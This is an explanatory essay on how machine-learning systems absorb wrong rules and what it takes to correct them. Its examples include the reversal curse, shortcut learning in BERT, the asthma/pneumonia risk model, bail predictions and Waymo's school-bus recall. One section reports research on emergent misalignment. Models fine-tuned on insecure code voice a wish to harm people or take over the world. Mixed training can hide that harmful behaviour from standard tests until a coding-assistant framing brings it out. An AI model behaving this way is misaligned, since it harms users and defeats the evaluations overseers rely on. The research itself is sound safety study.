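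Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The researchers suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. With t at 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering with 80 per cent confidence would then give an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model would do better to decline.

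### A thousand exposures or a hundred

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people to find out how many times a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it. The biographies gave details such as birth dates, universities and employers, usually in many different wordings. The researchers measured in bits how much knowledge the models stored. A birth date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possible values, so it contains about 16 bits.

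Models of the GPT-2 type stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At those rates, a birth date takes up the capacity of 8 parameters if it appears 1,000 times in the training text and 16 if it appears 100 times. These figures describe models that hold as many facts as they can store, so they do not give the minimum number of exposures needed to learn a single fact. A model with spare capacity may need far fewer.

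Other text can make rare facts much harder for a model to store. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it saw each one 1,000 times. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A website's name at the start of each of its pages could have a similar effect, because the model can learn which sources contain facts worth storing.

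### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on the order in which the training text gives the parts of a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small dataset of invented facts. Some facts put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), and others put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order.

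The researchers then gave the model the descriptions and asked for the names. It gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of the facts whose description had come first, and for none of those whose name had come first. In the second group, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Expanding the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help, and neither did adding other facts that appeared in both orders.

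Next-word training explains much of this. Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" increases p(B | A), the probability of B after A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that the sentence does not directly reinforce p(A | B), which the model needs to answer the reverse question. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, but nothing in the training makes the model's probabilities satisfy it, as the contradictory forecasts also showed.

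This is a failure of recall rather than logic. GPT-4 can infer that B is A if the prompt contains "A is B". In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, the models often failed to produce the name when asked a reverse question, but they could recognise it. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers.

The same thing happens with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of 1,000 celebrities. For Tom Cruise, it could name his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named correctly, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Most texts that mention Pfeiffer probably name her son first. Tuning to protect people's privacy may have lowered GPT-4's score, but Llama models without such tuning showed the same difference.

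The gap is smaller in newer models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source, and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. The gap may be smaller because the web states many well-known facts in both orders, so the result does not show that GPT-5 can learn a fact in one order and recall it in the other. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training data because so many facts are rare.

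Golovneva and colleagues propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, which greatly improved results on reversal tests. Models that learn by filling in missing words also do better. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), one such model, GLM, answered about 80 per cent of reversed questions on a test where Llama answered none. Changing Llama's training objective raised its score by about 70 points. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims a solution for ordinary next-word models that requires changes only to the training data.

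These methods may work by teaching the second direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that two-way training succeeded only when the model had to predict the name it would later need to recall. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. A model trained this way can answer the reverse question but may not have learned that one direction implies the other.

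### Counterexamples to a superficial cue

A model can also learn a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. A standard exercise is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that checks only whether all the words of "The actor paid the judge" appear in the other sentence would accept both inferences.

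*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found 2,158 examples in a widely used training set that supported this cue and 261 that contradicted it. The cue is therefore right in 89 per cent of the cases where it applies. Of the counterexamples, 133 were weak evidence against the cue because they contained a negation that a model could treat as a separate cue. BERT, a leading language model at the time, did well on the standard test but failed every case in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

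Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, made counterexamples by swapping subjects and objects in existing sentences. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply that 16 El Grecos contain the collection. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these counterexamples to about 297,000 ordinary examples. In a separate test, BERT got 53 per cent of swapped sentences right with 101 counterexamples and all of them right with 405.

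Training on swaps also improved accuracy on some other constructions. Accuracy rose from 33 to 83 per cent on misleading sentences with relative clauses, from 41 to 89 per cent on those with phrases such as "behind the manager", and from 28 to 73 per cent across all misleading cases of word overlap. But BERT still got only 13 per cent of the passive sentences right, and adding passive examples to the training data worked even less well. Accuracy on the standard test stayed the same, although BERT now did worse on specially constructed cases where the word-overlap cue was correct.

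Min and colleagues think BERT had already learned much of English grammar in its earlier training, so a few hundred examples were enough to teach it to use that grammar in the new task. It may not have learned passives well enough for so few examples to work. The same distinction could explain why KataGo was still open to new versions of the circular attack after training on thousands of special games. Its network may have had no general way of recognising loops, so the extra games could not teach it to use one.

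*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how the small open model OLMo-2 1B compares two things, such as the areas of two countries. In the first 1,000 training steps, its answers on several such tasks depended mainly on how often the training text mentioned each one. Text often mentions large countries more than small ones, so frequency is a useful but unreliable guide to size. Kasparov suspected that AlphaZero made a similar mistake with the bishop.

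### A few thousand examples with wide effects

Berglund's invented facts and Min's swapped sentences changed models less than the researchers hoped, but fine-tuning can also change a model far more than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world in reply to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the result and reports a stronger effect from sets of 6,000 requests answered with incorrect advice in other fields than from the code.

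In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeat the code experiment and say the original headline figure was probably too high. GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 code examples and a new test of 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour. In one sentence, someone the speaker trusted had betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with the speaker ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code had the speaker threaten the person with a gun.

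GPT-4o again became more harmful. Of 12 open models, only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more harmful in both training runs, and three others did in one of the two. The effect seems to depend partly on size, since both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters.

More surprisingly, DeepSeek had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of about 40 training steps, when its answers to other questions showed no clear change. Each step used 128 examples, so it reached that level after about 1,000 examples. The harmful answers appeared later in training. Across the affected training runs, models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average at the last check before the wider change appeared.

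The table lists the main counts. For the facts, the examples are repetitions of a single fact, while for the sentence and code tasks they are different examples of the same pattern.

| Model | Task | Number of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B (Kandpal and colleagues) | Answer trivia questions | About 10 documents per fact | 25% correct |
| BLOOM-176B | Same | About 10,000 documents per fact | Over 55% correct |
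| GPT-2 type (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Store invented biographies | 100 exposures per fact | 1 bit per parameter |
| GPT-2 type | Same | 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 bits per parameter |
| GPT-3 (Berglund and colleagues) | Recall a name in the trained order | 30 wordings per fact | 96.7% correct |
| GPT-3 | Recall a name in the reverse order | 30 wordings per fact | 0% correct |
| BERT (Min and colleagues) | Reject swapped subjects and objects | 101 counterexamples | 53% correct |
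| BERT | Same | 405 counterexamples | 100% correct |
| BERT | Reject all misleading word overlaps | 1,215 counterexamples | 73% correct, up from 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Write insecure code | About 1,000 examples | At least 93% of the task learned, no clear change elsewhere |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Same | 5,400 examples | Unrelated answers 3.1 to 4.4 points worse on a 10-point scale |

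### Why such a change is hard to confine

A simple model shows how training on code can affect answers on other subjects. Suppose a system's tendency to give harmful answers is a + b for programming, a + c for medicine and a + d for finance, where a is the part all three share. All four numbers start at zero, and training on bad code raises a + b to 1.

Training by small steps changes a and b equally, so each ends at 0.5. The tendency in medicine and finance therefore rises to 0.5, although the training data contained no medical or financial examples. Leaving a at 0 and raising b to 1 would fit the code just as well, but nothing in the data favours this narrower solution.

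Suppose the developers add good medical answers, which keep a + c at 0. Training then ends with a = 1/3, b = 2/3 and c = −1/3. Medical answers are harmless again, but the tendency in finance is still 1/3. To remove the tendency everywhere else, the developers would also have to include good examples from finance and any other subject that depends on a. Confining a change can therefore take many more examples than causing it, because causing it only requires moving a shared part, while confining it requires examples from all the other subjects that depend on that part.

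Real models have billions of parameters, but some evidence from them supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that narrow fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misbehaviour is easier to produce than misbehaviour limited to a single task.

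But the effect spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content made the training about half as effective at producing harmful answers. These results depend on another language model's scores, which agreed only moderately with human ratings.

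Mixing good examples into the training data can hide harmful behavior from standard tests instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless, helpful answers. DeepSeek appeared normal on standard questions with every mixture. When instructions presented it as a coding assistant, it gave harmful answers to the same questions, and did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code.

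## Systems that decide about people and traffic

In the 1990s, several computer models learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent home patients who needed intensive care. Older legal models have made contradictory decisions about bail and human rights, and Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software to prevent it. Such errors are harder to correct than a wrong value for a bishop, because the consequences of a decision about a person may take months to appear, or never appear, and experiments can injure people.

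### Asthma and pneumonia

If a hospital could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, it could admit them and treat the others at home. That would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospital stays carry their own risks. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could make this prediction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, a network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived in about 86 per cent of pairs. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, did so in 77 per cent.

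Another model in the project was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. The care was so effective that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

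Some invented figures show how this misleads a model. Suppose that 20 per cent of asthma patients with pneumonia die without intensive care and 5 per cent die with it, and that 90 per cent receive it. Their death rate in the records is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

In one of the project's real datasets, 10.86 per cent of 14,199 patients died. A model that predicted a 6.5 per cent death rate for asthma patients would match the records and rank these patients as safer than average. If the hospital sent them home because of this ranking, 20 per cent would die.

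The model estimates P(death | patient, usual care), but the hospital needs P(death | patient, sent home). More records of the same kind would only make the 6.5 per cent estimate more precise. Players' choices can similarly distort the record of bishops, but a network that takes the whole chess position as input can correct for this. Even a complete description of the patient on arrival would not be enough, because the treatment comes afterwards and the model's advice would change it.

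Whether the asthma rule is an error therefore depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers such a model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally receive, and the records contain the outcomes of that care.

### Changing the rule by hand

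The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

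Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more accurate type of model that people can still read. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability of death and β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age or temperature. The last sum covers ten pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. With 46 features, that makes 56 graphs, and a doctor can look at each one separately.

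On this dataset, the model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 2 percentage points here, so making the model readable reduced its accuracy only slightly.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a doctor can edit the asthma term. Suppose a patient has an average risk of 10 per cent before the model considers asthma, and the asthma term is −0.3 (the real model has such a term, but this value is invented). The predicted risk falls to 7.6 per cent. If the doctor sets the term to zero, the risk returns to 10 per cent, and if the doctor changes it to +0.3, the risk rises to 13 per cent. Neither edit changes the other curves.

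The edit doesn't require data from new patients because the doctor already has evidence that the dataset lacks. But medical knowledge shows the direction of the change much more reliably than its size, and the held-out records can't be used to determine the size. Those records come from patients who received the same care as those in the training data, so the edited model would probably score slightly worse on them even though it would be safer to use.

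The graphs showed other patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps again because these patients received earlier and more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues would remove or edit those terms too if further investigation confirmed this explanation.

They also found an unexpected knowledge gap at normal heart rates. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients, which meant that staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, which includes the whole normal range for adults. If a hospital later began to enter normal heart rates, the model would evaluate most of its patients using a part of the curve that was not based on any data. The curve for age had a more ordinary gap above 100, where it dropped, probably because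 there were so few patients of that age.

This method depends on someone recognising a suspicious graph. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors knew. The method also becomes harder to use as models grow. In the same study, a model that predicted which patients would soon return to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients instead of examining every term. A language model has billions of parameters and no separate graph for a condition such as asthma.

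### Bail decisions and human rights cases

Courts and lawyers often disagree about the right decision in a case, so it is hard to measure a legal model's accuracy. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked two such models for consistency in 2023, as they had done with chess engines and forecasts.

In one check, researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail. They took the records of 1,560 suspects from data that journalists had collected to investigate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For each suspect, they created ten variants with the same personal details but a better or worse criminal record. They changed the number of earlier crimes, or switched the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony, a more serious crime. A worse record should not make bail more likely, whatever the right standard for bail is.

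In 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5 per cent, GPT-3.5 refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one. Each suspect had several variants, any of which could produce a contradiction, so the rate for a single comparison is probably lower.

Fluri and colleagues think the model did better here than on forecasts because its input had only a few features. It could apply a simple rule to the charge and the number of earlier crimes, and such rules are mostly consistent. A rule that refuses bail to everyone with an earlier conviction would pass this check perfectly but could still be unjust or predict reoffending poorly.

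The other model used the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether there had been a violation. It was a version of BERT for legal text that the researchers had trained further on such cases. They reworded one fact in each of 500 test cases and checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. When they chose the fact at random, the model's decision rarely changed, and only when its original probability of a violation was close to 50 per cent.

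Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily had a much larger effect, reversing 50 per cent of the findings of no violation and 7 per cent of the findings of a violation. The random test had therefore made the model look far more reliable than it was. The researchers needed access to the model's internals to find this fact, but a lawyer without that access could try rewording each fact in turn. Kasparov's plan against AlphaZero relied on the same kind of deliberate search.

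The results show that a legal model can have these faults, but both models are old, so the results are not a good estimate of how often a model from 2026 would have them. The best recent language models are nearly consistent when a problem states all the evidence, but this may not extend to a long case file.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail decisions have another problem that a better model would not remove. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Suppose a court follows a system's advice on 1,000 suspects and jails 300, of whom 200 would have committed no crime if released. The court can discover that some of the 700 it released were more dangerous than predicted, but it gets no evidence that jailing the 200 was a mistake.

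AlphaZero has the same problem with moves it underrates, but its designers could add random noise to make it try them, since a bad move in training harms no one. A court could also release some suspects at random to test the system's predictions, but mistaken releases might harm other people.

A prediction can also change the outcome it is about. Imagine a suspect who has a 30 per cent chance of being rearrested if released now, but a 60 per cent chance if released after several months in jail, having lost a job and a home. The court releases suspects with a predicted risk below 50 per cent and jails the rest until trial. A prediction of 30 per cent therefore leads to release and a risk of 30 per cent, while a prediction of 60 per cent leads to jail, which raises the risk to 60 per cent.

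Each prediction is accurate once the court has acted on it, so later records would support either one. Fluri and colleagues call such a prediction a fixed point and note that there may be several. Their consistency checks do not allow for this, so a check that compared answers of 30 and 60 per cent for the same suspect would report a contradiction, even though either could prove accurate. The accuracy of the prediction also does not show whether the court should have jailed the suspect, which is the more important question.

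### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, explained why its cars had broken this rule in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had features to keep cars from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. Moving out of a bus's way is usually sensible, but not when children are getting on or off.

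Waymo says these features caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they gave priority to staying stopped. It formally recalled the software on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which already had the update.

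The defect looks like a context-blind value, because the software gave too much priority to clearing the way when doing so was dangerous. It is weaker evidence than the asthma rule for a general fault in learning from data, because the recall report does not show whether the software learned this priority from examples or engineers wrote it in.

It is also unclear how many violations the defect caused. Waymo linked it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cites 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The district counted from the start of the school year in August, but most cars received the faulty release only in mid-September, so some of its cases may have had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*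 (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any from before the release would also need another explanation.

### After the update

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop its service at the times in the morning and afternoon when children ride the buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), which also reports that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December.

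In early December, the district offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The tests lasted four hours. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026), Waymo described the tests as data collection on various light patterns and conditions. The district then recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing its total to 24.

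On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). A local broadcaster had counted at least 22 cases by then, and seven of the videos showed children.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus. The immediate mistake was the assistant's, though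 retraining the car's software to recognise the situation might have made the question unnecessary.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the Austin count is too small to confirm this. The district recorded 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of school up to 20 November. At that rate, the five or so weeks of school between then and 14 January, excluding holidays, would have produced about seven more. The district's count, plus another incident that NTSB dates to 14 January, gives six more. The number of Waymo cars in the city may also have changed.

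The regulator was still investigating in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the 2025 update was an adequate remedy. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said all its cars had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

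If that statement is right, the later improvements probably worked, at least in the situations the cars have encountered. At the rate of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have recorded more than 30 violations in the school weeks between March and early November, so a count of zero is very unlikely to be luck unless Waymo's cars were encountering far fewer buses. But the claim comes from Waymo itself, and its cars could have committed violations without receiving citations.

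### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

People account for nearly all the violations for passing stopped school buses in Austin. FOX 7 Austin reports that the district had issued more than 7,000, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.3 per cent of the total. These figures don't show whether Waymo was better or worse than people, because the district didn't say how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus.

Travis Pickford of the district's police said that about 98 per cent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received many. This seems to support Kasparov's view that people correct their mistakes more easily than machines, though many of these drivers may not have met another stopped bus that semester. Waymo's software also drives a whole fleet, so it has far more opportunities to repeat an error than any one person. A correction to that software can reach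 the whole fleet too, which is why Waymo could update more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks.

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than the school-bus cases alone suggest. The company reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

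These comparisons depend on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company applies a 32 per cent correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. Some critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with average human-driven cars, some of them old or driven by distracted people. They argue that the figures may mainly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

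A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by car insurers, supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's estimates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher. The study used data from 2021 to 2024, so it does not cover the software that caused the recall.

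Neither set of crash figures would reveal the school-bus problem. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled defect, and a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone does not raise a crash rate. Even an injury would hardly change the average. Waymo puts the reduction at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars were still involved in about 185, and one injured child beside a bus would have raised that total to about 186. Rare blunders are similarly hard to detect from a chess engine's rating. Infobae reports a related criticism by Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that combined safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

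The low crash rate still matters to a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars, since it may mean that far fewer people get hurt. A school district deciding whether to allow them near its buses needs data from encounters with buses instead. The district had this data only because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

### What a counterexample costs

DeepMind's program played about 80,000 chess games a minute in training, and every game ended with a result nobody could dispute. The Austin cameras recorded 24 violations in about five months. The contractor's staff had to review each video, and the district's police had to decide whether the driver had broken the law, before a citation could be issued.

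In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the collision, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, based on the company's model. Chess researchers can return to a position and try another move, but nobody can replay this scene with a human driver, so the comparison depends on the model's assumptions.

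The asthma rule shows most clearly why a correction that is easy in a game may be unacceptable elsewhere. In the example above, the model predicts a death rate of 6.5 per cent, but the rate for asthma patients at home is 20 per cent. The difference is 0.135 and the standard deviation of a single result is 0.4. By the formula used earlier for chess games, the number of results needed to reveal the error is

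n = (2 × 0.4 / 0.135)² ≈ 35.

To detect the error by experiment, the hospital would have to send 35 asthma patients home, and about seven of them would die, five more than with intensive care. Detecting a small error about the bishop takes far more trials, 710 games, but a chess program could play them in a fraction of a second. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect unbiased data, so the researchers had to rely on doctors to recognise the error.

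Developers can sometimes stage a dangerous situation safely, as Waymo and the district did in the parking lot. KataGo's developers used a similar method when they started training games from prepared positions with circular groups. But those positions followed the same rules as real games, and the program could play on from them thousands of times. The four-hour session in the parking lot, with two cars and seven buses, could supply examples of different lights and stop arms, but not of street traffic like that on 12 January, when the car stopped and other drivers kept passing the bus.

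## Corrections that do not depend on more examples

A designer who knows that two cases deserve the same value can make a system treat them alike without collecting new examples. This removes the contradiction, but the shared value may still be wrong. Designers can also combine several differently trained systems, give a language model documents to read, or let a person steer the machine, as Kasparov proposed. In experiments, people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

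### Averaging over equivalent positions

Suppose a network gives +0.60 for a position without pawns and −0.20 for its mirror image. A program can evaluate both boards every time and report the average, +0.20, for either one. If the true value is 0, averaging reduces the first error from 0.60 to 0.20 and leaves the second the same size. But if the true value is +0.60, the first evaluation was right, and averaging makes it wrong by 0.40.

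More generally, let a and b be the two evaluations, m their average and y the true value. Then

½[(a − y)² + (b − y)²] = (m − y)² + ((a − b)/2)².

The left side is the average squared error of the separate evaluations, and (m − y)² is the squared error of their average. Averaging therefore reduces the squared error by ((a − b)/2)², or 0.16 in this example, whatever the true value is. It leaves the error that both evaluations share. If the network overrates a bishop by the same amount on both boards, the average has the same error.

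A pawnless board has eight equivalent orientations. Averaging the network's evaluations of all eight makes a program fully consistent under rotation and reflection, because rotating or reflecting the board only changes the order of the numbers being averaged. This takes eight network evaluations instead of one, so in a fixed time the engine could examine only about an eighth as many positions. Searching more positions also removes many contradictions. Averaging may therefore not be worthwhile for an engine that only has to win games.

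Designers can avoid the extra evaluations by building the symmetry into the network. In the simplest case, a program adds up a weight for each piece on each square, and mirrored squares share one weight. A bishop on the third column from the left then counts as much as one on the third from the right, and the program learns about both from the same games. But the symmetry does not hold while a player can still castle, so the designer has to know exactly when to apply it.

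### Fixing the direction of an effect

A worse criminal record should never make bail more likely, but GPT-3.5 sometimes broke this rule when Fluri and colleagues tested it. They note that similar contradictions also occur in decision trees and simpler neural networks.

If a model adds up weighted features, a designer can prevent such contradictions with a monotonic constraint, which fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. For example, the score for granting bail could include the term −u²n, where n is the number of earlier crimes. The parameter u can take any value during training, but −u² is never positive, so another crime can't raise the score.

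A language model reads the record as text and has no single weight for the number of crimes, but a program around the model can enforce the consistency rule. Suppose the model grants bail to a suspect with no earlier crimes, refuses it with one, and grants it again with two. A strict program would grant bail only if the model grants it for that record and every better one, so it would refuse suspects with one or two crimes. A lenient program would grant bail if the model grants it for that record or any worse one, so it would release them. Both programs are consistent but reach opposite decisions about these suspects, so choosing between them requires a judgment about bail beyond the consistency rule.

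A monotonic constraint could also have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective. The records alone would give asthma a negative effect on predicted risk, and the constraint would hold that effect at zero, much like a doctor's edit. An effect of zero is still too low for asthma patients who go home without intensive care. The model might also learn the same pattern from a related feature that the constraint does not cover, such as a prescription for asthma medicine.

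### A team of chess players in one network

These rules work only for faults that somebody has already recognised. Combining several systems can help with unknown faults, provided the systems make different mistakes.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained a version of AlphaZero that contains ten players. They share one network, which receives a label for the player along with the board. One player tries only to win. The other nine also receive a reward for playing differently from their most similar teammate:

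r = (1 − (D/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′).

Here φ is a list of numbers describing where the pieces stand after a move, ψ is the average of these lists over the player's games, and ψ′ is the teammate's average. D is the distance between the two averages, and ℓ is the distance the designers want. The product φ · (ψ − ψ′) is high for positions that are typical of this player but not of the teammate. When D reaches ℓ, the reward falls to zero, so the players can concentrate on winning. If D exceeds ℓ, the reward discourages further differences.

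The resulting players castled at different times and tended to play different pawn structures and openings. In a difficult position, each player searches separately, and a rule then selects one player. The rule used in most of the tests selects the player with the lowest evaluation among those whose evaluations are close to the highest, to guard against overconfidence.

The gains varied widely between puzzle sets. With 100 million simulations per position, the team solved 9.2 per cent more than its results-only player on a set of 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had found hard for engines. On four other sets, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 per cent, within the margin of error, to a gain of 1.7 per cent. The results-only player was at least about as good at puzzles as an ordinary AlphaZero with the same amount of training.

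Often a player on the team had the right answer, but the selection rule chose a different player. Someone who knew the solutions and picked the right player each time would have solved at least 15.8 per cent more of the enthusiasts' puzzles than the results-only player. When the players disagree, some of them are wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

Training the team took no more computing power than training one AlphaZero, but using it requires a separate search for every player. To check whether the benefit came only from the extra searches, Zahavy and colleagues had the best player search several times with different random choices. The varied team still solved more puzzles at every team size and search budget they tried.

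In games against an ordinary AlphaZero, the team was about 50 Elo points stronger, compared with 30 for the results-only player. The 50-point figure probably overstates the team's strength, because for each opening the researchers chose the player with the best results in 499 other runs of that opening against the same opponent. A team facing a new opponent would have no such record.

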